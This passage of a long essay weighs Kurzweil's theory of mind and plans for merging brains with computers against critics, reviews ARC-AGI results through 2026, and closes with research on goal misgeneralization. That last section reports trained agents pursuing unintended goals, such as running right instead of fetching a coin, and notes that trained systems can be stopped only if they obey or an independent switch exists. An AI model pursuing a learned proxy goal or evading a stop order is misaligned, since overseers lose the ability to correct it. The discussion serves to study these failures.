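In a 2013 interview with Fortune, *can we reverse engineer the brain*, Kurzweil said that the neocortex "all runs the same algorithm". He acknowledged that this first step in his argument goes against much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. He put each module at roughly 100 neurons. With 300 million modules, that makes 30 billion neurons, almost twice the 16 billion or so that anatomists usually count in the human cortex. The discrepancy doesn't refute his argument, since the modules could be smaller or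 fewer, but it shows how approximate the 300 million figure is.

In *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, a review of the book for The New Yorker, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2012) pointed out that the idea was old. It resembled the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and was even closer to a system that the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins had proposed several years before. Marcus objected more strongly that Kurzweil had never tested the theory by building a computer model and comparing its predictions with human behaviour. Kurzweil relied instead on thought experiments, such as noticing how hard it is to recite the alphabet backwards. This difficulty suggests that people store memories as ordered sequences, but it is not evidence that the whole neocortex uses one method. Kurzweil also cited a paper that found a grid-like structure in the brain's wiring. Marcus replied that everyone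 already knew the brain had structure, and that the open question was what the structure does.

He also thought the theory explained too little. Rodents presumably recognise patterns in hierarchies too, but they don't talk. The theory fits nearly anything an animal does, so it can't explain why only humans have language or why people struggle with self-control. This is a serious problem for the second step of the argument, because Kurzweil has to assume that the number of modules explains the difference between a mouse and a person. If it does, adding more modules might produce another such difference.

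The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out imagining, intending, calculating and feeling pain. In a passage reprinted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, he also noted that the theory resembles the word-recognition machines Kurzweil had built. Marcus had the same suspicion. The resemblance explains why reading words is such a convenient example, but it doesn't refute the theory, because an engineer's machines can be a good source of hypotheses about the brain.

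McGinn's other complaint was that Kurzweil treated groups of neurons as little people who see and read. In a 2013 letter to The New York Review of Books, the neuroscientist Joe Herbert agreed that Kurzweil's book confuses brains with computers, which recognise patterns differently, but insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognise and understand things. McGinn answered that neurons do not think but enable a person to think, as wings enable a bird to fly. The merger argument can survive this point because artificial modules would only have to enable a person to think, as neurons do.

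### What deep learning's success supports

Marcus wrote in 2012 that hierarchical pattern recognisers "still stink". His example was a Google system that had taught itself to recognise cats from ten million YouTube videos but scored only 15.8% at sorting images into 20,000 categories. Random guessing would score 0.005%, so the result was better than he made it sound. First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms* repeated the critics' point that such systems succeed only within narrow boundaries. Networks with many learned layers have since learned to translate, write programs and solve contest mathematics, as R1-Zero did. Kurzweil's defenders can reasonably say that he judged the approach's potential better than Marcus did.

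Kurzweil explains the success by the number of layers. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, whose Perceptron, a network with a single layer, could recognise printed letters when Kurzweil covered part of them but not when he changed their size or font. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would fix this. A small example shows why layers matter. Suppose a unit should respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t:

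- With neither input on, it must stay silent, so t is at least 0.
- With either input on alone, it must respond, so a > t and b > t.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so a + b ≤ t.

These conditions contradict each other. If a and b are each greater than t, and t is not negative, their sum must also be greater than t. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and a third responds when the first does and the second doesn't. (Kurzweil writes that the task requires feedback, but a second layer is enough.)

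This explains why a machine benefits from a hierarchy, but it does not show that the brain uses the same one. In 2012 Kurzweil argued that there must be a close mathematical equivalence between the biology and the machines, because otherwise the machines would not work so well. His later book contains a good counterexample. He writes that a person catches a ball by moving the glove so that the hand and the ball keep a familiar relative position, not by solving the differential equations for its flight. A robot that did solve the equations might catch the ball just as well. Two systems can succeed at the same task by different methods, so the success of one is weak evidence of how the other works.

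The match with Kurzweil's own theory is also looser than it appears in hindsight. In 2012 he was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models, a statistical technique he had used for speech recognition. He also wanted to combine pattern recognition with precisely coded knowledge, a combination he said "essentially describes a human with a computer". Successful systems often combine the two, as AlphaGo Zero did with its hand-written search. People also learn from far less material than language models do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 50 years would hear 365 million, while DeepSeek's base model trained on about 40,000 times as many words and word parts.

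Deep learning therefore supports a weak form of the third step, that machines can learn useful hierarchies of patterns, but not the claim that they run the brain's algorithm. *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar by the science writer Sam Kean, quotes Kurzweil conceding that the "cognition" of IBM's Watson is quite alien to ours. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but one of its rejected guesses for an elected body with 736 members was "universal suffrage".

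### Joining a brain to a computer

Kean asks whether people could simply connect their brains to programs that process information so differently, or whether the result would be a jumble. The problem would remain even if the brain and the program used the same method. Two copies of a neural network that start from different random weights can learn to read equally well, yet the fifth unit in one is usually unrelated to the fifth unit in the other. Kurzweil's theory implies the same about people. If experience builds each person's hierarchy, engineers can't know in advance where a given person's modules for the letter E or for irony are, and would have to work out the connections for each brain.

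Brains and machines don't have to be alike to be linked, either. Existing brain-computer interfaces use a program that learns from examples which electrical signals accompany which attempted words or movements, and the program doesn't have to resemble the brain. This answers part of Kean's worry, since a program can learn to translate between unlike systems, but it leaves open how much can pass through the link.

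In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with the motor neurone disease ALS who had 256 electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, a computer system turned the signals into about 32 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, and got 97.5% of the words right. In 2025 Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues described a woman who could not speak after a stroke. With 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain, she reached 47.5 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024. Elon Musk's company Neuralink uses 1,024 electrodes per person, mainly to let paralysed people control computers. It said in September 2025 that twelve people had its implant.

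These results matter a great deal to people who cannot speak or move, but they are a long way from merging people with machines. A choice among 1,024 equally likely words carries 10 bits, so 47.5 words a minute is at most about 8 bits a second. The larger vocabulary carries about 17 bits a word, so 32 words a minute is at most about 9 bits a second. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports that Kurzweil regrets Meta's decision to stop work on a device that predicted with 97% accuracy which words users were thinking. That figure can mislead unless readers also know how many words or sentences the device had to choose from.

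| | Interfaces in people, 2024–2025 | Kurzweil's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | About 250 to 1,024 electrodes | Some connection to the upper levels of about 300 million modules |
| Direction | Mostly out of the brain | Both ways |
| What passes through | Attempted speech and movement | Abstract thought |
| Method | Surgery | Nanobots that nobody has built |

Giving each module its own electrode would take about 290,000 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's 1,024, or a little over 18 doublings. Kurzweil says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. Even at that pace, 18 doublings would take about 24 years, so the link would arrive in the late 2040s, not the 2030s. But neural recording has improved more slowly than computing. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled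 about every seven years. At that rate, 18 doublings would take well over a century. The plan may not need an electrode for every module, and a new technique could break the trend. Still, Kurzweil's best evidence for his dates is about computing, and cheaper chips do not make brain surgery safer or clinical trials shorter.

He has some evidence for a two-way link. Kean reports that existing implants can partly replace the hippocampus, a structure that helps form memories. But partly restoring a function the brain already had is a smaller task than giving it new layers for thoughts nobody has had before.

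### Who would direct the merged mind

Even if engineers solve all this, the biological part of a merged mind would be much slower than the artificial part. Kurzweil says that human neural processing runs at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion. At those speeds, the biological part would complete one step for roughly every ten million steps of the artificial part. It could still set a direction and receive results, as a person does with a computer now, but it could not follow the work in between. Merging removes the problem of checking only if the artificial part counts as the person, so that the person is checking their own thoughts.

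Goals raise a similar difficulty. Kurzweil says that the pleasure and fear centres in the older parts of the brain set our goals, and that the neocortex redirects these drives. More neocortex would thus make people better at pursuing their goals without determining what they should want. He writes that the digital brain needs a purpose too, and suggests "contributing to a better world", then asks for whom it should be better. Somebody has to answer that before or during training, as with any other learning system.

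The cloud also has owners, and if most of a person's neocortex ran on a company's servers, the company could change it, read it or switch it off. The New Republic criticises Kurzweil for showing little suspicion of the states and corporations that would run such systems. Kurzweil expects the technology to spread widely, as smartphones did, but a few companies can alter millions of people's smartphones overnight. A person who depended on the cloud for most of their thinking might have less control over the machine than today's users, because they couldn't refuse an update without losing part of their mind.

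### Symbiosis and "mind children"

Some writers expect people and machines to become interdependent without joining brains to computers. In *Information in the Biosphere* (*Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, 2016), Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp compared digital technology with earlier major transitions in evolution, such as multicellular life and language. They argued that in each transition living things found a new way to store and copy information. They estimated that the genomes of all living people contained about 10¹⁹ bytes, and that digital storage in 2014 held about 500 times as much. Biological and digital information might compete, or they might form a larger "superorganism" with a division of labour and little conflict.

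Kurzweil also describes the history of the universe as a series of stages in information processing. But the argument by Gillings and colleagues doesn't depend on his theory of the neocortex or on an implant, because it concerns changes in society rather than in the individual brain. Its weakness is that it measures stored bytes, which include many copies of the same video, so growth in storage is poor evidence of growth in intelligence. Symbiosis also covers very different relationships. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live by themselves, and the comparison leaves unclear whether people would be the cell or the mitochondrion.

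The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson is more doubtful that anything unique is coming. He compares stars, animals, brains and machines by how much energy flows through each gram of them in a given time, which he prefers to measures of information. In a 2012 essay, he argued that the technological singularity would be no more significant than many earlier transitions. Kurzweil treats a symbiosis of people and machines almost as the destination of cosmic history, while Chaisson sees it only as a possible next step.

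The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who taught Kurzweil at MIT, gave machines a larger role than Kurzweil did. In his 1988 book Mind Children, Moravec described intelligent machines as our children and expected them to take over from biological humans. Minsky wrote in a 1994 essay that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. Both shared Kurzweil's premise that a mind depends on how it is organised, not on what it is made of, and both thought people might move their own minds into machines. They differ from him on what has to survive. Kurzweil thinks the future goes well if people become the superintelligence, while someone who sees machines as our children can consider a future good even if no present person, enhanced or not, takes part in it.

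The comparison of machines to children has some literal basis, since language models learn from human writing. But a model can learn what people know without caring about the same things. It can learn to predict a love letter and a ransom note equally well. Parents usually have other reasons to expect some affection from their children, including shared biology and years of mutual dependence, which training doesn't provide.

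### Whether the merged person would be the same person

Kurzweil's sixth step requires the person to survive the change. Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes him defining himself as "a pattern that persists in time". The New Republic reports that he compares this pattern to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk or a flash drive because the ones and zeros are the same. Moravec defended much the same view and imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer.

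The usual objection is that a pattern can have two copies. If a machine copied someone's brain exactly and left the original alive, both people would have the pattern. One might then break a leg while the other didn't, so they cannot be the same person. Kurzweil accepts that the copy and the original are equally the same person as before, and says that people will have to get used to it. But someone about to die may not find much comfort in knowing that a copy will live on. The comparison with a picture file doesn't help here, because nobody minds which copy of a photograph survives.

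Gradual extension avoids this problem, since it never produces two people at once. Everyone's brain changes from childhood onwards, and nobody concludes that the child has died. But Kurzweil's plan involves far more change than growing up does. If the artificial part becomes thousands of times larger than the biological one, the original pattern becomes a very small part of the new one, and the case that the person has survived depends entirely on the continuity between them. Philosophers do not agree on whether continuity is enough. If it is, people can live through the arrival of superintelligence by merging; otherwise, machines still succeed them as Moravec described, but more gradually. Asking the merged person would not settle the question, because a survivor and a successor with the same memories would both sincerely claim to be the person who agreed to the procedure.

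## The argument that human thinking with patterns is different in kind

The physicist Robert Logan rejects a premise of Kurzweil's plan for a merger, that brains and machines do much the same kind of work. In *Thinking in Patterns and the Pattern of Human Thought*, Logan and Tandoc (2018) grant that computers recognise patterns, but think that only people can rework patterns into new ones. Logan had already applied this view to the singularity in a 2017 paper with the communication scholar Adriana Braga, *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*. They argued that no computer will ever match human intelligence, so the singularity will not come, and people will go on telling machines what to look for. They reprinted the paper in *AI and the Singularity* (2020), with essays by supporters and sceptics.

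### Recognising patterns and restructuring them

Logan and Tandoc define recognition as picking a pattern out of what one perceives, and restructuring as changing patterns in the mind to suit a purpose. In one of their examples, from anthropology, two peoples draw fine distinctions among animals where they need them. The Fore of New Guinea hunt birds and divide them into many precise kinds, but they make no such divisions among butterflies, which are of little use to them. The Tzeltal of Mexico don't divide up butterflies either, but they do distinguish the larvae, which they eat and which damage their crops.

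The most ambitious kind of restructuring is abduction, the invention of a hypothesis. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If cows that eat wild garlic give milk that tastes of it, and this cow ate some, then its milk will taste of garlic. Induction goes from cases to a rule. If every cow from the lower field has given garlicky milk, then the next one will too. In abduction, a farmer knows only that the milk tastes of garlic, and guesses that wild garlic is growing in the field. Logan and Tandoc credit computers with deduction and count machine learning as induction. They think abduction may be uniquely human, because the explanation is not in the data and somebody has to imagine it.

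Logan and Tandoc also suggest how people acquired this ability. Fire drew families together into larger groups, where people had more dealings with each other than they could easily track. Spoken words made this easier by grouping many experiences under one label, as "water" covers rain, rivers and what people drink. Words then let people think about things that were not in front of them, which led to invention, science, art and religion. Logan and Tandoc admit that this is a guess and not science, since nobody can test it. Even if it is true, it explains only how humans came to form hypotheses, not whether a machine could do so in another way.

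Logan and Tandoc's account of creativity makes it harder to exclude machines. They say that new ideas come from new connections between old ones, and that random firing in the brain may help people find those connections. A computer can also combine stored ideas at random and keep the useful combinations. Logan and Tandoc also believe that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind, and they use this to explain how the human mind came to differ from the minds of other primates. If more and better pattern processing did this for a primate, they need to explain why it could not do the same for a machine.

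### A machine with nothing to want

Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Logan and Braga argue that only living things have a sense of self and act in their own interest. They reason that something without a self can't have purposes, and that without purposes it can't have curiosity, emotion or judgement about what matters. They think imagination depends on all of these, and that a computer, which runs on logic, can only find new ways of stating what somebody already knows.

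Logan and Braga's best example is the number zero. The Greek philosopher Parmenides argued that "nothing" cannot exist, and they believe this reasoning kept Greek mathematicians from inventing a symbol for it. Mathematicians in India were more practical. To record 302 from an abacus, they wrote the 3 and the 2 with a mark between them that meant "leave a space", and the mark became a number. It made modern arithmetic possible, even though it was a mistake by Parmenides' logic.

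The example shows that strict logic can hold back invention, but it doesn't show that computers must reason as Parmenides did. A computer's circuits carry out logical operations just as neurons obey the laws of chemistry, and neither fact determines what kind of thinking the whole system can do. For example, a neural network that gives a photograph a score of 0.84 for "cow" has not deduced anything from axioms.

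Logan and Braga also argue that developers would have to program curiosity into a machine, so it could never be more curious than its developers. By the same reasoning, no Go program could play better than its programmers. They discuss the program that learned Go by playing itself, which they wrongly attribute to OpenAI, and call it perhaps the biggest challenge to their view. They answer that a game is a closed system with fixed rules, whereas life is open and great discoveries break the rules. This argument is better than the one about programmers, and researchers can test part of it by putting machines in situations without giving them the rules.

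They proposed their own conversational test, in which they thought a clever questioner could easily unmask a computer by asking whether it had ever been in love or what its saddest moment was. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. So questions of this kind don't reliably expose a machine, though the result isn't evidence that GPT-4.5 has had experiences such as being in love.

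### Whether acting in the unknown takes a body

In *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* (2021), the media scholar Jakob Svensson traces the difference to the body. He starts from Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century philosopher who divided intelligence into two parts. *Ratio* calculates with fixed categories. *Intellectus* notices where the categories don't fit and adjusts them, and it depends on knowing that one does not know everything. Real situations keep changing in ways nobody foresaw, and Svensson thinks handling them takes a living body that is present as they unfold.

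He illustrates the danger of *ratio* alone with software that predicts crime. The program sends officers to a neighbourhood where police have made many arrests. The officers make more arrests there, so the program sends more officers. Somebody with *intellectus* would ask whether arrests measure crime or only where the police have been. But a police chief with a paper map could make the same mistake, so the example is better evidence against a careless choice of data than against machines.

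Svensson's evidence that the body matters to intelligence includes an experiment on plants. The ecologist Monica Gagliano repeatedly dropped potted mimosas, which fold their leaves when disturbed. After a few harmless drops the plants stopped folding them, and they still didn't fold them when dropped days later. Svensson takes this to show that learning doesn't need a brain. He may well be right, but if intelligence doesn't depend on one particular organ, it is less obvious that it depends on organic matter. A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that a system has to act and observe what happens to cope with the unknown. Robots and programs can do that too, and Svensson himself concludes only that he is sceptical that computers will manage it.

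Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks that language models have too little contact with the world, but he blames their training. In 2024 he compared the amount of visual data a child takes in with the amount of text used to train a large model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimated that the two optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. He put the model's training text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some 50 times less. Much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so the ratio exaggerates the child's advantage in useful information. Still, long before children can read, they learn by watching that a dropped cup falls.

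LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one word at a time accumulates errors. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with this probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of a mistake at each word, is 1%, the chance that the answer is still correct is 37% after 100 words and less than 1% after 500. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. R1-Zero learned to recheck its earlier steps, and recent models could hardly write long working programs if every mistake ruined the result.

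LeCun wants machines to learn, from video and other sensory data, to predict the results of their actions and to use those predictions to plan. He expects such machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually. His argument is therefore against a particular design and does not support the view that some human abilities are beyond any machine.

### People as pattern matchers

Logan, Braga and Svensson all rely on assumptions about human thought as well as about computers. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumptions about human thought. They reviewed 363 articles and concluded that people also think largely by statistics, association and approximation. According to the review, both people and machines are biased, distort what they remember, and make decisions that are hard to explain. People who dismiss a language model as a mere pattern matcher often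 compare it with an idealised human who reasons by deep understanding.

Some of the evidence in Logan and Tandoc supports the comparison with machines. They describe how infants learn language partly by tracking which sounds tend to follow which, a task similar to predicting the next word. But Tremblay and colleagues set out to argue that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike", and a narrative review lets its authors choose which studies to emphasise. Tremblay and colleagues also accept that people and machines differ in embodiment, intention and conscious experience. Similar mistakes don't prove a similar mechanism either, since a tired clerk and a worn adding machine can both get sums wrong.

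### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Comparing whole minds is unlikely to settle the disagreement, but some of the disputed abilities are narrow enough to test. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle of this type, the shape with the most holes might turn red each time. Several rules may fit the examples, for instance if that shape is also the largest in every one, so the solver has to infer the most plausible rule, which is a small-scale form of abduction.

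The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% on the private puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2026*, on the technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner announced that December, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Commercial models were already at that level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, on the news site The Decoder. One contest entry, a network with only 76 million parameters that did not start from a pretrained model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It is far smaller than a large language model, so a good part of the skill doesn't require training on most of the internet.

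A program with no neural network shows how a machine can come up with a hypothesis. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that turn each first grid into the second. It varies its candidates, keeps those that are both simple and accurate, and varies them again. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That score is low by the standards of late 2026, but people can read every step of its reasoning, and no step needs a self or an emotion. The search does depend on building blocks that Case and Danger supplied, including ready-made detectors for basic patterns.

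### Learning a world that nobody explains

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Svensson's unknown situations and to the open systems of Logan and Braga. It consists of 135 small games, played in turns, that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to try things, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved every game. The yardstick for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level is:

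(human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the machine needs 100, the machine scores 1% rather than 10%, so a machine that tries everything scores close to zero. The score for a level cannot exceed 100%, and later levels count for more.

When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then examined 160 runs by two slightly later models. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, published in The Decoder, describes the findings. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container and dip it to copy a picture in the corner. GPT-5.5 misidentified another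 game, which was about combining keys, as *Breakout*, an arcade game with a paddle and bricks. These failures match Logan and Tandoc's description almost exactly, because the models recognised parts and familiar patterns but did not combine them into something new.

The failures did not last. The table shows the main results for the rest of the year. Some models have two scores because the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves.

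| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's common harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

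The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Astra's two best scores also came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

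The Standard harness score gives the fairer comparison between companies because every model is treated the same way. The other score is better evidence of whether a machine can learn an unexplained world at all, since a person playing the same game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. When OpenAI first complained about this in July, Chollet set a sensible rule, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the company reports them and their cost.

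A score of 62.7% is also better than it looks. A model could get it by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the human yardstick (1 ÷ 1.26² is about 0.63), or by matching the yardstick on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing the rest. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. This is hard to describe as recognising only patterns that somebody programmed it to look for.

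Companies may have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, which would make the results weaker evidence of general ability. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. Even if the models did practice on similar games, people also bring years of experience with games to a new one.

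The games are also much simpler than the situations Svensson has in mind. Each has a few objects, exact rules and a definite way to win, and the designers know the answer. Success shows that a program without an organic body can explore, form hypotheses and act on them in such a world. It is weak evidence that the same program could calm a frightened patient or notice that a bridge sounds wrong, and it does little to answer LeCun's point about physical experience.

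### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics offers a harder test, because no designer has the answer. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and links where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The loops around a cube's six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces, but it is difficult to prove for every such network.

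OpenAI has published the proof, so mathematicians can check it. If it holds up, it counts against Logan and Braga's claim that logic only restates what people already know. Nobody knew that these assumptions led to this result, even though a proof does, in one sense, restate its assumptions. Finding a proof also involves guessing which constructions and intermediate steps might work, which is closer to abduction than it looks from the finished proof. The result is still a narrower achievement than inventing zero, because the question and the concepts already existed.

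A discovery in biology is harder to assess, because the hypothesis can come from one party and the evidence from another. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model. Both accounts could be true. The model might have found something in the laboratory's data that the biologists had missed, or it might have repeated a conclusion they had already drawn. A complete record of what the biologists gave the model and what it then proposed would help show which happened. Without one, the case would be poor evidence for or against machine abduction, however useful the enzyme is.

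### What people still contribute

The tests show that machines can recognise patterns that people did not program them to find, and can form and test hypotheses about rules that nobody has told them. This refutes the strongest claims that human thinking is different in kind. Whether machines can invent a concept as new as zero once was is still open. The ARC Prize Foundation is planning a test of something like this, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

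People also still choose most of the questions, and none of these tests required a machine to decide that a question mattered. Chollet and his colleagues designed the games, and mathematicians chose the double cover conjecture as worth proving. The organisers of the ARC Prize said that in 2026 frontier AI could work exhaustively through open problems "once they are formalised". Turning a vague puzzle into an exact problem is often the hard part, and the mathematician Paul Erdős is famous for the problems he posed as well as the ones he solved. Zhao and colleagues found that a machine can set itself exercises, but theirs did so for a reward that researchers had written.

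Logan and Braga give a good example of another human task, checking results. In 2017 a detector at Hanford, in Washington State, picked up what looked like gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. The automated software reported nothing from the other two detectors, which would normally have meant a false alarm. Reed Essick went through the data from the Livingston detector in Louisiana by hand and found the signal, which the software had rejected because of a glitch. The source was in a blind spot of the third detector, in Italy. Logan and Braga conclude that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence. But the software was following a fixed rule for discarding bad data, and another program could have searched the rejected data. The episode shows that an independent check is valuable, but it need not always come from a person. In the same editorial, Logan and Braga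 also write that AI is too young for anyone to reach a conclusion about the singularity.

### Why a human advantage would not settle the relation

People may still have an advantage in posing questions and inventing concepts, but the speed at which another advantage shrank is one reason not to base a theory of superintelligence on it. In March 2026 people solved every ARC-AGI-3 game while the best machine scored 0.37%, and by December the best machine score with the common harness was 81.2%. Progress on games with exact rules does not guarantee similar progress in judging what matters, but it does make machines' current failures a poor basis for predicting that they will always fail.

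A difference in kind would not rule out superintelligence. Logan and Braga compare human and machine intelligence to apples and oranges, but concede that forms of singularity that don't try to duplicate human intelligence are "altogether possible". This concession undermines much of the claim in their title. Good, Vinge and Chalmers were concerned with what a machine could do, and a system could far exceed people at science, strategy and engineering without humour, curiosity or any feeling for beauty. If it also had no purposes of its own, people might find it easier to keep as a tool, so on that point Logan and Braga may have given a reason for optimism rather than a reason the singularity cannot happen.

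Creativity and control also do not always go together. A health minister who could never invent a drug can still decide whether hospitals may use it. A city council, by contrast, might ask a machine for the cheapest way to prevent floods and receive a design that no engineer can understand. The council would have made the contributions Logan and Braga want people to keep, by posing the question and deciding that floods were worth preventing, but it would still have to take the answer on trust.

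## Authority over systems whose goals are learned

A council that builds a flood defence designed by a machine, which no engineer understands, has to trust both that the machine was competent and that its goal was to prevent floods, not something that only looked like flood prevention during testing. Ordinary software rarely raises the second worry, because programmers write its behaviour in code that others can read. When developers train a system, they reward its behaviour and then have to infer the goal it has learned by observing more of its behaviour.

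Programs written by hand can also surprise people. A payroll program might pay somebody twice, but the mistake is in its code, and an engineer who finds it can correct it. A trained network has no line of code that contains its goal, so developers who dislike its behavior change the rewards or the examples, train it again and check the results. People can stop such a system only if it has learned to obey an order to stop, or if they keep a switch that works whether or not it obeys.

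A system's "goal" here means the objective that best predicts what it does across many situations, whether or not the system has an inner wish. For example, the goal of winning predicts a chess program's moves.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

An agent (a program that takes actions) might start each level of a game in the middle of a corridor, with a coin worth 10 points always at the right-hand end. Over 100 levels, an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has learned to go right would both score 1,000 points. Training changes the agent only through its reward, so training on these levels doesn't favour either goal. Someone watching the agent play them couldn't tell which goal it had learned.

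| Learned goal | 100 levels, coin always on the right | 98 levels with the coin on the right, 2 on the left | 100 levels, coin always on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go right | 1,000 | 980 | 0 |

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually without the coin. It had kept its skills on the new levels without pursuing the intended goal. The researchers argue that this is more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skill to cause very bad outcomes.

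In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It had come to treat keys as an end rather than a means, as people also do with money.

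In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But developers have to notice which features coincide before they can separate them. This is much harder with an office assistant than with a coin and a wall, because "do what the user needs" and "do what the user will approve of" usually earn the same reward.

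It is also hard to predict which goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its own mazes.

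*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the general condition in which two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. Training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal, though ambiguity alone does not make the wrong goal more likely.

### What earlier training leaves behind

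Brown and Young wanted to know whether developers could predict a learned goal from the way they had trained the system. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. If each object has a score, a simple model of consistent preferences gives:

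probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When A's score is one point higher, an agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, even though training had never rewarded them for choosing between two such objects.

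The agent also kept values from the first stage through the second. If both objects were crosses, it came to value crosses more and learned less about the second object's colour. Reversing the order could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model with only a few adjustable numbers.

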